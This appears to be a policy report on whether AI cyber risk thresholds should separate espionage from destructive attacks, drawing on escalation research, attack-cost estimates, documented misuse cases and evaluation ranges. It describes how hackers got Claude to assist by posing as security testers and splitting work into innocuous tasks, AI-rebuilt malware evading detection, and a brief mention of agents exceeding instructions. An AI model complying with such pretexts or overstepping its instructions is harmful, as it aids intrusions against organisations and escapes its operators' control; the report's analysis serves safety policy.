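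According to Buchanan and Cunningham, Chinese scholars have endorsed proposals for both countries to stay out of each other's nuclear command systems. Such a rule would prohibit spying on those systems as well as sabotaging them. Nobody has enough evidence to estimate how likely a nuclear misunderstanding of this kind is, but the possible harm is so large that even a very small probability matters.

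### Why most cyber operations have not escalated

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan gave the best-known opposing argument in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). A government that wants to retaliate with a cyber operation may not have suitable access ready, because access takes a long time to gain. Even with access, the effects of its operation are uncertain and often limited. Using a capability may also reveal it, so the victim fixes the flaw and the attacker loses a source of intelligence. Borghard and Lonergan also think governments will rarely answer a cyber operation with military force, because such operations seldom do enough damage to justify it.

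Both sides of this dispute agree that serious attacks need long preparation. Borghard and Lonergan argue that this makes quick retaliation difficult, while Buchanan and Cunningham argue that it means many intruders will already be inside important networks when a crisis begins. They disagree mainly about how much damage leaders will expect when they find an intruder. Leaders who expect to lose control of the air force may act sooner than leaders who expect a day without trains.

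States have mostly responded to cyber operations with restraint. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Valeriano and Jensen (2019) analysed 272 known operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and looked for a cyber response within a year. They divided the operations into espionage, disruption (low-effort harassment such as flooding websites) and degradation (more demanding efforts to damage or destroy networks). Disruption and degradation both count as destructive effects here. The table gives their counts and the percentages calculated from them. They rated the severity of responses from 0 to 10, with sustained national damage and deaths starting at 7, and found none above 6.

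| Kind of operation | Number | Any cyber response | Response rated 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 148 (54%) | 41 (28%) | 22 (15%) |
| Disruption | 89 (33%) | 30 (34%) | 7 (8%) |
| Degradation | 35 (13%) | 17 (49%) | 6 (17%) |

About two-thirds of the operations drew no cyber response. Victims responded to degradation more often than to espionage, which supports the idea that damage provokes more than theft does. But the more serious responses followed 15% of spying operations and only about 10% of disruption and degradation operations combined. Valeriano and Jensen attribute most of these serious responses to American operations against Russian and Chinese hackers, in which the United States waited inside the hackers' networks and then struck at particular threats. The figures therefore reflect American methods as well as the kinds of operation that states respond to.

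The data have other limits. Victims cannot respond to thefts they never discover. The figures also leave out sanctions, indictments and military responses, and some operations listed as espionage may have been preparation for attack. Most importantly for Buchanan and Cunningham's argument, the United States had no military crisis with either China or Russia during the period.

Some destructive operations may even calm a dispute. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian aircraft, floods of traffic hit Turkish state banks and government websites. Valeriano and Jensen treat these attacks as a substitute for a more dangerous military response. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study by the European think tank Interface, calls this idea "pressure relief" and finds that theory and evidence still support it.

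Events in 2026 are less reassuring. According to *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Segal and Ferren, 2026), at least 12 American states reported attacks on water and wastewater utilities in July, and some operators lost control of their equipment. Segal and Ferren link these attacks to hackers backed by Iran, and cite an August report in The Telegraph that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. Iran was already in conflict with the United States, so the attacks are weak evidence about whether hacking can start a war. But they suggest that the restraint of 2000 to 2016 may not last once a conflict has begun.

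Valeriano and Jensen are sceptical that cyber operations have led to much escalation in the past, but they doubted that this pattern would last. They warned that the more aggressive American policy of 2018 could lead other powers to treat every intrusion, including espionage, as preparation for attack. They share Buchanan and Cunningham's concern about how victims will interpret spying in future.

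### When spying steadies relations

Spying can also make war less likely. A government that knows little about a rival's forces may prepare for the worst, but good intelligence can show it that the rival is not about to attack. The historian John Lewis Gaddis made this argument about the Cold War in his 1986 essay *The Long Peace*, which counts satellite reconnaissance among the reasons the superpowers avoided war. Their 1972 arms control treaties barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance.

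The argument applies only partly to cyber espionage. A photographic satellite can count missile silos but cannot disable them, and the country being photographed knows this. A hacker who reads a general's email may learn something equally reassuring, but may also be able to delete the email or shut down the server. A victim that discovers the hacker therefore becomes more anxious, even as the spying country becomes less so.

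The balance between the two effects probably depends on the target. Reading a foreign ministry's messages can reveal a government's intentions, and the ministry's computers don't control weapons. Entering an air-defence network may be just as informative, but it gives the network's owner far more reason to fear the intruder. A framework that treats all espionage as destabilising, or all of it as harmless, would not account for this difference.

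### Red flags for state behaviour

Interface tries to define which operations below the level of armed conflict a victim should treat as irresponsible. The study draws on 34 interviews, a survey of 29 experts and a workshop, with particular attention to Chinese campaigns. It proposes seven red flags, all of equal weight:

1. Causing physical harm, injury or death.
2. Inflicting widespread psychological harm.
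3. Intervening in domestic political processes, such as elections.
4. Triggering physical disruption or destruction.
5. Placing access or malicious software in civilian infrastructure for later disruption.
6. Preparing the battleground for a future war by entering military systems.
7. Lacking or losing control of the operation.

Some of these flags depend partly on the intruder's purpose, which a victim often cannot establish, so Interface also looks at the target and the tools. An intruder in an electrical grid raises the fifth flag because interference there would affect civilians almost at once. Software that can wipe data or manipulate industrial equipment is further evidence. For the sixth flag, Interface distinguishes air defences, warships and nuclear command systems from defence contractors and military academies, where an intruder is more likely to want information.

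Volt Typhoon shows why the target matters more than the tools. The group left little software to examine, but Interface still counts the compromise of American infrastructure as a red flag because disruption could be the only goal.

Ordinary political espionage raises no flag, but some thefts do. Interface doubts that stealing a national leader's medical records would necessarily call for a firm response. But it lists the theft of 1.5 million citizens' health records as an example of psychological harm, because such a theft creates public anxiety. The seventh flag can also apply to spying, because hackers who break into thousands of systems and leave them open may let criminals in, even if they wanted only a few of the victims' files.

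Interface wants governments to respond firmly to these red flags so that other states learn where the limits are, but some of the responses it proposes could be dangerous in a crisis. For example, it suggests that a state that finds software built to disrupt industrial systems may be justified in disabling the attacker's systems first. This might prevent a blackout in peacetime, but during a standoff over Taiwan it would be very close to the first use of force that Buchanan and Cunningham fear.

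### What AI changes

These arguments about escalation mostly concern human hackers, so applying them to AI models is largely inference. The most obvious change is that AI could increase the number of intrusions. Suppose, for illustration, that each intrusion into an important network has a 1% chance of being discovered in a crisis and looking like preparation for attack. If the chances are independent, 20 intrusions give about an 18% chance that this happens at least once, and 200 give about 87%. A government that used AI only to spy on more networks would still increase this risk.

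Leaders might also get used to the intrusions. If they expected to find hundreds in any crisis, a single discovery might alarm them less. But this would help only with commonly hacked targets, since no government is likely to regard an intrusion into its nuclear command system as routine.

AI could also give governments less time to work out what an intruder intends. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that AI tools can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. If models also cut the work between entering a network and damaging it from months to hours, a leader who found an intruder would have more reason to act at once. Governments could also prepare retaliatory attacks on demand, which would weaken Borghard and Lonergan's argument that the necessary access is seldom ready. Defenders will have AI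 too, and might use it to identify and remove intruders sooner. But even perfect analysis of the evidence could not show whether an intruding government will attack if that government has not yet decided.

More people will also be able to break in. The teenagers who alarmed the Pentagon in 1998 did not work for any government, and AI could help many more amateurs carry out similar intrusions. One of them might enter a military network out of curiosity on the day two countries' aircraft collide. AI agents that exceed their instructions could cause similar alarm by entering systems their operators never chose as targets.

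### Purpose or target

The risk of escalation gives some support to a separate, stricter threshold for destructive effects. Governments find it hard to ignore a visible explosion or blackout, and in the older data they responded to degradation more often than to theft. A model that helps people cause such damage creates a risk of retaliation that a model useful only for reading a target's email does not.

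However, inadvertent escalation to war begins before anyone has caused damage, and a spy can start it as easily as a saboteur. If a company tolerated more espionage capability in its models because spying seemed less provocative, it could release one that helped many more intruders get into sensitive networks. A split into collection and destruction also has no clear place for intrusions that prepare for a later attack. Volt Typhoon took little information of ordinary intelligence value and, as far as the agencies have reported, has not destroyed anything, so an assessor could put it in either category or in neither.

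On balance, the risk of escalation more strongly supports a threshold based on the target. Help with entering nuclear command, early-warning or air-defence systems, or the operational technology behind power and water, would need strict treatment whatever the intruder's purpose. Help with entering an ordinary office network could fall under a general threshold. In the railway, the signalling computers would belong to the first group and the staff email to the second. The freight lists would be harder to place, because they reveal the army's movements but can't be used to stop a train.

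This conclusion is an inference from research on state behaviour, and none of these scholars proposes such a threshold for AI models. The threshold would also be of little use if the skills needed to break into an office network were enough to break into a power station's control systems.

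## Which skills the two kinds of operation share

A model is less likely to be good at spying and poor at destruction, or the reverse, if the two involve much of the same work. The railway's hackers took mostly the same steps for either purpose, but some steps take far more skill and labour than others, and AI models do not help equally with all of them.

### What each stage costs

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger of AI in cyber is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. To find out which stages are expensive, the team at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reviewed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and records of past breaches, and identified seven common types of attack. They then asked ten of Google's security experts what it would take to repeat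 13 major operations.

Eight of the 13 were thefts of information, including the OPM and SolarWinds breaches. The other five were destructive: Stuxnet, the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, NotPetya, the WannaCry ransomware and a ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. The experts assumed an attacker as skilled as a typical security specialist at Google, working without AI. They estimated the working days and expenses for each of seven stages, and the team converted the days into money.

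The table gives the average shares of the total cost, rounded. The last column is an inference.

| Stage | Share of cost | How spying and damage differ |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | 19% | To damage a physical process, the attacker must study the equipment as well as the network |
| Building the tools | 36% | Only the payload differs |
| Delivering them | 8% | Little difference |
| Exploiting a weakness | 10% | Little difference |
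| Installing a lasting presence | 3% | Spies usually need it for longer |
| Controlling it from outside | 6% | Spies usually need to be quieter |
| Acting on the goal | 18% | Spies copy and sort information; saboteurs disrupt systems |

The first six stages make up more than four-fifths of the cost, and both spies and saboteurs go through them. This favours a single threshold, because a model that lowers the cost of these stages helps both. But the figures may understate how much of the cost is specific to destructive attacks. The tool-building stage in the second row includes building the payload, so it probably also includes the work of learning how to wreck Iranian centrifuges. Only two of the 13 operations attacked industrial equipment, and Rodriguez and colleagues did not publish separate averages for theft and damage.

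The last stage can be expensive for spies too. Its average cost was $525,000, but only $16,500 without SolarWinds. That stage of SolarWinds probably cost so much more because the Russian hackers had to choose among thousands of possible victims and then work through the files and email of the ones they picked.

The team also tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking exercises, and concluded that AI mainly gave attackers more speed and scale. That conclusion is now more outdated than the cost estimates, because newer models can do much more at the expensive stages.

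### Getting to the right machines

Studying a target mostly means reading and keeping notes, which a model can do for many targets at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that had AI agents search for exposed systems around the clock, using the findings from each search to guide the next.

The same group used Anthropic's model Claude to look for unknown flaws in security and network products. One of the group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates. Finding flaws and turning them into working tools was the largest cost in the Google estimates, and spies and saboteurs can use the same flaw to break in.

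*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches nearly 14,000 actions to a public catalogue of intruders' methods. In 69% of the accounts, the user wanted help developing tools, mostly malicious software.

Intruders often don't need a new security flaw to get in, because they can trick people into giving them access. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that automated much of this work. Its AI workflows set up deceptive websites, sent messages and monitored for victims who responded, while human operators mainly adjusted the workflows.

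After entry, an intruder has to move from the first computer to the ones that matter. Only 54 of the 832 banned accounts used AI for this, but they scored well above average on Anthropic's risk scale. AI can make this stage very fast. In one extortion case, intruders went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A saboteur may have further to go, because careful owners keep operational technology separate from the office network.

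### What spies need after the break-in

Spies need to stay unnoticed, sometimes for years. Defenders could once slow them down by learning to recognise their tools, because replacing a tool took skilled work. The Russian group had AI agents test its malicious software against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it.

However, help with hiding is a poor sign of espionage. Guru and colleagues found attempts to evade defences in 84% of the accounts, including those of ordinary criminals. Volt Typhoon also hid for years, apparently to prepare for destructive attacks.

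Copying files is usually easy for someone who already controls the computer that holds them. Finding the few that matter is harder, and used to require many analysts and translators. The Russian group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group also spent several days working out the design, parts and suppliers of a military drone's vision system from stolen software.

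Searching stolen data for useful information is the one stage that belongs almost entirely to espionage, but it would make a bad basis for a threshold. Finding the important email among a million stolen ones takes the same ability as helping a lawyer search a client's documents, and almost any good general-purpose model has it.

### What saboteurs need after the break-in

Erasing the railway's schedules takes very little skill beyond what an intruder needs to copy them. To make the damage last, the intruder also has to find and disable the backups, but can do that with the same skills used to move through the network. Tampering with backups can also help a thief. In one of Anthropic's cases, a political activist altered a victim's backups so that restoring them would let the activist back in.

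Damaging a physical process is harder. The attacker has to know what the equipment does, how it will respond, what its operators will see and which safety systems will activate. The errors in Triton show how hard this is. Timing also matters, because a government that wants to stop trains during a crisis needs its access to work at that time. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, writes that the attacks of summer 2026 took months to prepare.

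AI can supply part of this knowledge. A security executive told Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that hackers once had to buy an industrial device or study its manuals before they could attack it. A model can read the manuals for them. Manuals don't show how a particular water works has connected its pumps, so someone still has to steal the plans or study the site from inside. A model that is good at collecting and sorting documents would help with that too, so some espionage skills are also useful for sabotage.

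### AI in espionage and extortion

In September 2025, Anthropic detected what is now the best-documented case of AI-assisted espionage. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), hackers who Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

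The hackers got Claude to take part by posing as employees of security companies testing their clients' defences. They also broke the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to intrusion and the choice of which data to take.

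Claude worked with the least supervision when collecting information. In one example, it spent two to six hours searching a database, copying the contents and ranking them by intelligence value, while a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Every step before the final choice of data would have been just as useful to someone who wanted to delete the database.

Claude also made mistakes. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Such errors probably matter less to a spy than to a saboteur. A spy can try another password, but a saboteur who relies on a false description of a safety system may reveal himself before he does any damage.

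*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case, from 2025, in which a criminal with limited technical ability used Claude to extort 17 organisations in a month. The AI looked for ways into their networks, entered them, took sensitive data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. The criminal directed the work much more closely than the Chinese hackers later did. But although the criminal wanted money and the Chinese hackers wanted secrets, the two operations needed nearly the same abilities from the model.

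The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are larger:

- The Russian group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.
- Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. Others broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers.
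- The political activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations, got into at least 14 and published a searchable database of people connected with a political movement.

None of these hackers used Anthropic's most capable models, so someone with unrestricted access to such a model could do more than these cases show. They are also the most notable cases Anthropic found, which makes them a poor guide to typical misuse.

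### AI in attacks on operational technology

In January 2026 an unknown intruder broke into the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. Researchers at the security company Gambit later recovered the intruder's files, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The intruder used Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's models to process the collected information.

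The intruder had shown no interest in industrial equipment. But while mapping the office network, Claude found a server connecting that network to the utility's operational technology, identified why the server was important and suggested a way in. The login attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the operational technology.

Dragos concludes that current models add no new industrial capability but make operational technology easier to notice for intruders who are already in an office network. The second point is more worrying for setting thresholds. An intruder who came for data nearly reached the controls of a water system because the model pointed them out. A company that tolerated more espionage capability on the grounds that spies leave control systems alone would be relying on spies not noticing those systems, and a model can identify them.

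*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, August 2026) reports a more deliberate effort, in which hackers were using AI-generated scripts against a family of industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and machines. The scripts could both read and change the controllers' contents. The five American agencies judged that the hackers were probably studying their targets to prepare for later disruption, and that AI had dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to write such tools.

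The warning came soon after the July attacks on American water utilities. Hackers targeted more than 100 systems by CISA's count, according to Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026). In some towns they changed the water pressure, and officials advised people to boil their water. Sabin reports that the type of device in the agencies' warning played a key role in the attacks. This is the closest thing to a public case of AI-assisted physical disruption. But the agencies describe the AI-generated scripts as part of study and preparation, so it is unclear how much AI contributed to the changes in pressure.

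The extortion cases include one possible threat to physical equipment. After breaking into an energy company, the criminals claimed they could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports only the claim, not any damage.

### Why most known misuse is theft

Most of the documented cases are thefts of information. Every major intrusion in Anthropic's September report involved taking data, and the Google team's examples of AI use at the final stage of an attack also involved information, such as finding sensitive documents in a large store.

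The figures from the 832 banned accounts are more balanced. Guru and colleagues found that 56% of the accounts used AI to gather data from victims' computers. But removing data from a network and "impact", the catalogue's category for disrupting or destroying systems, each made up 2.8% of all the actions they recorded. Impact includes locking files for ransom and flooding websites with traffic, so the figure shows that attackers ask AI for help with disruption, but it doesn't show that many of them are trying to damage power stations.

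Motive probably explains much of the difference. Criminals can sell stolen data or demand money for it. Governments want intelligence every day but rarely want to black out another country's cities. The pattern is also older than AI, since espionage was the most common kind of operation in Valeriano and Jensen's data. Some recent intruders could also have done more damage than they did. The Chinese-speaking group that searched for zero-days gained the ability to change a retail company's live systems, but Anthropic does not report that it damaged them.

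Lack of ability may explain why so few cases involve operational technology. The intruder in Mexico tried to reach it and failed. But this was one attempt, with a model available in January 2026, and it stopped at a login page, so it didn't test whether Claude could have operated the pumps.

Uneven detection also skews the record. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, and nobody sees what an attacker does with a downloaded model on a private computer. A long theft produces thousands of requests that a company could notice, whereas a saboteur might ask only a few questions that look like an engineer's. Victims notice a blackout, but they cannot tell that AI helped to cause it unless someone recovers the attackers' files, as Gambit did in Mexico. If a company bans an account halfway through an operation, the intrusion looks like espionage even if the hacker was planning sabotage.

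The shortage of destructive cases is therefore weak evidence that models cannot help attackers cause damage. On ordinary computer networks, the intruders had the access they needed to cause damage but mostly chose to steal. For operational technology, there is too little evidence to tell whether attackers were unable to cause damage or not interested in doing so.

### One ability or two

The argument for a single threshold is that better general programming and reasoning improve the skills needed for both espionage and destructive attack. No source here directly makes this argument about thresholds, but several provide evidence for it. A Russian spy, criminals after money and a lone activist all used the same kind of AI system. Anthropic concludes that intent now distinguishes state hackers from other attackers more than sophistication does, and CyberScoop summarises Anthropic's report as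 showing that AI has removed state hackers' advantage in skill. If one model can do the work of all these attackers, separate thresholds based on skill would mostly measure the same ability.

Industrial knowledge may not remain an exception for long, because so much of it is written down. Claude recognised the Mexican gateway even though the intruder contributed no industrial knowledge. Experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said that the expertise and effort needed to attack operational technology had long discouraged hackers, and that AI was dramatically lowering this barrier.

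The best evidence for two thresholds comes from CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian-linked group. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) reports a finding by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, that the group spent 18 months building tools to tamper with controllers from different manufacturers. The group learned to rewrite the controllers' instructions and falsify the readings that operators see. It didn't need a zero-day to get in, because the controllers were open to the internet.

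In this case, entry was easy and the hard part was understanding the equipment, which reverses the usual order of difficulty. The hypothetical damage model would be very useful to such a group, yet it could stay below several companies' thresholds.

Tests by the security company Frenos suggest that skill at attacking industrial systems can vary a great deal between models. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of ten models produced working attack plans in about 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 18 to 32%. If the second three are nearly as good at ordinary hacking as the first three, then skill at ordinary hacking does not guarantee skill at industrial attacks. But Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check this. A low score might also mean that a model declined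 the requests, and a successful attack takes more than a good plan.

On this evidence, the skills required differ most clearly between attacks on ordinary computer networks and attacks on operational technology. Spying on an office network and damaging it require almost the same abilities, so separate thresholds there would give an assessor very little information. Damaging physical equipment requires additional knowledge, and a model could have more or less of it than its general hacking ability would suggest.

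A second threshold for that knowledge would probably matter least for the strongest models, which may already have both abilities, and could matter more for weaker ones. In the Frenos tests, the best foreign model that anyone can download succeeded in 36% of attempts, and the best American one in 5%. A downloadable model could stay below every threshold for finding zero-days and still usefully help someone who has found a water company's controllers exposed to the internet.

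## Whether current evaluations can tell them apart

A company that wants a separate threshold for damage to physical equipment needs a way to test whether a model can cause it. Most published tests of AI hacking measure whether a model can break into a system. They stop near the point where an attacker in a railway's network, for example, has an administrator's powers and could either copy the freight lists or shut down the signals.

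### What counts as success

In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve hidden text called a flag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used these tasks since 2023. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives slightly later figures of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error.

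Evaluators put a flag, a piece of worthless text, on a computer so that a model can prove it got in by retrieving the text. This resembles intelligence collection because the model copies information, but a model that can read the flag could often delete it as well. A high score is therefore evidence that the model can gain access, and the test ends without the model collecting intelligence or causing damage.

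Exploit benchmarks test whether a model can write working code that takes advantage of a software flaw, usually to make the target computer run whatever instructions the attacker chooses. Those instructions could copy files or erase them, so these benchmarks normally don't distinguish espionage from destructive attack either.

Some exploit tasks have a more specific end point. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, gives them real software and devices to attack. In one case from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device that let an app change or delete text messages it only had permission to read. That meets the US computer crime statute's definition of damage because it impairs the integrity of data. In another case, the model took control of a widely used database program, which would let an attacker read the data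 or do other things with the server. Irregular combines all such challenges into one score, so an auditor cannot tell from it how good the model is at either espionage or destruction.

A cyber range is a simulated network where a model must carry out the many steps of an attack in order. Many designers make control of the network the final goal. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) is a ranking of models as "cyber weapons" by the consultancy Booz Allen. Its attack sequence typically ends when the attacker controls the domain, the system that manages a network's accounts and permissions. An attacker would want that control for either espionage or destruction.

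Human uplift trials give the same task to people who have an AI model and to similar people who have only their usual tools, then measure the difference in how well the two groups do. The organisers choose the task. These trials are the most direct test of a threshold based on uplift.

Using such a trial to separate the two hazards would be expensive, because it would need roughly four times as many people as a trial of one task. To learn whether a model helps novices more with sabotage than with theft, organisers need four groups, one with the model and one without it for each task. Comparing the model's effects on the two tasks is less precise than measuring its effect on one, so each group has to be about twice as large to reach the same precision.

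| Kind of test | What counts as success | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | Retrieving hidden text | Neither; the text proves access |
| Exploit benchmark | Working code that uses a flaw | Usually neither |
| Cyber range | Reaching the final goal, with partial credit for earlier steps | Varies; often control of the network |
| Human uplift trial | People with the model do better than people without it | Whatever task the organisers set |

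AISI also summarises progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months in November 2025. This shows how quickly general hacking ability is growing, but the length of a task doesn't show whether it serves espionage or destruction.

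### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Two of AISI's ranges come closest to a comparison between spying and sabotage. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended corporate network. It has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The model has to explore the network, steal credentials, move from one computer to another and figure out how unfamiliar programs work.

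*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that the range's final objective is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI describes the same range as running from reconnaissance to "full network takeover". An assessor would classify the first end point as collection and the second as access. Almost all of the 32 steps are about reaching the data, so the choice between the two matters less than it seems. The objective also specifies which database to copy, so the range barely tests whether a model can recognise valuable information.

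"Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In its April account, AISI describes the attack as focused on operational technology but does not specify what the model must finally do to the equipment. An auditor should get that detail from AISI's technical paper on the ranges before treating a success as evidence of destructive ability. Reading a controller's settings would be collection, and changing them so that the tower failed would be a destructive effect. Taking over the controller without doing either would only be access.

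In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, and AISI has left a route for it to find. The table gives the results from spring 2026, when models first solved the ranges.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not solved; 16 of 32 steps on average | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 of 32 steps on average | Not solved |
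| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The scores for the newer version come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and those for GPT-5.5 come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The two versions of Mythos Preview have caused some confusion. The research group Epoch AI explains that some evaluators tested an early internal version with cyber abilities close to GPT-5.5's, while Anthropic gave selected partners a much stronger one. An auditor who finds a score for "Mythos Preview" should check which version the evaluators used.

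The Decoder reports that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing The Last Ones, and that open models trailed the leading closed models by about seven months in the same tests.

The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty, since models solved the 32-step range before the seven-step one. The earlier Mythos Preview scored zero on Cooling Tower, the industrial range, but AISI found that it had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. AISI warned that the failure therefore does not necessarily show weakness in operational technology. The newer version's seven failures might have the same cause or a different one, and we can't tell which from the overall score.

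### Six out of ten against three out of ten

The newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones twice as often as Cooling Tower, but ten attempts at each are too few to conclude that it was better at stealing data than at attacking industrial equipment.

If the model had the same chance of success in both ranges, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The model succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. There are 167,960 ways to distribute nine successes among 20 attempts, and in 62,120 of them one range gets at least six. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and it gives p = 0.37. Researchers usually want p below 0.05 before they treat a difference as real. Even if the model had succeeded only once in Cooling Tower, compared with six times in The Last Ones, p would have been about 0.06.

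If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, evaluators would need about 42 attempts at each range to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A more cautious formula, better matched to Fisher's test, gives about 49. The cost is not prohibitive. One run of a range with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85 according to The Decoder, so 42 runs at each of the two ranges would cost about $7,100 in total.

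The newer Mythos Preview's improvement on The Last Ones, from three successes to six, has the same p-value, so taken alone it could be luck too. But the newer version also solved a range that no earlier model had, which strengthens the case for a real improvement.

More attempts would remove the uncertainty due to chance, but the two ranges would still differ in their networks, weaknesses and number of steps as well as their purpose. A model might succeed in 60% of attempts at one and 30% at the other only because the way into the second is harder to find.

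Deciding whether to split a threshold also requires results from several models, because a gap measured in one model, however precisely, would show only that one task is harder than the other. To justify two thresholds, some models have to be better than others at theft but worse at damage, or the reverse. The spring results contain no such reversal, since the model that did best on The Last Ones was also the only one to solve Cooling Tower. A single underlying ability would produce this pattern, but a handful of results from two companies' models is weak evidence for it.

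### The evidence for Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI rated Astra Critical based on evidence about its ability to find and exploit software flaws. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that preliminary results were too strong to rule out that rating. It decided on the rating on September 1, after combining automated benchmarks with expert-led assessments.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model may have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, gives Astra's score on the newer flaws as 39%.

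The drop from 100% to 39% shows the risk of tying a threshold to a benchmark score. The model may have remembered some of the older answers, or the newer flaws may have been harder. In either case, a threshold of "90% on ExploitBench" would have measured something other than the ability to attack current software.

In the expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting with only an ordinary user's privileges. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement how much the experts guided the model, which matters because the zero-day part of the Critical definition requires the model to work without human intervention.

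None of these tests has an end point specific to theft or damage. The evidence fits OpenAI's definition, which does not refer to the intruder's purpose, but an auditor can't cite the rating as proof that Astra is good at espionage or sabotage.

### Zero Energy

AISI's tests in December 2026 added evidence about complete attacks. Zero Energy is the hardest range AISI has built. Despite its name, it simulates the office network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research, not a power station, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI designed it over five months with advice from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no planted way in.

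GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, although AISI thinks it might have with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. The median successful run cost about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the 12 successes, but the five hours in its headline refer to the fastest run.

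Several conditions affect what these scores mean:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them.
- The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would.
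- The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

The missing defenders and the setup error probably made the task easier. The small network could have made it easier or harder, because it gave the models less to search but fewer ways in. AISI treats the results as a minimum for what the models can do. Twelve successes out of 12 don't show that a model would always succeed, since one that succeeds 78% of the time would produce that record about 5% of the time.

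AISI says the results support the Critical rating because the models devised and carried out new attacks on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. Both Astra models also did original security research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

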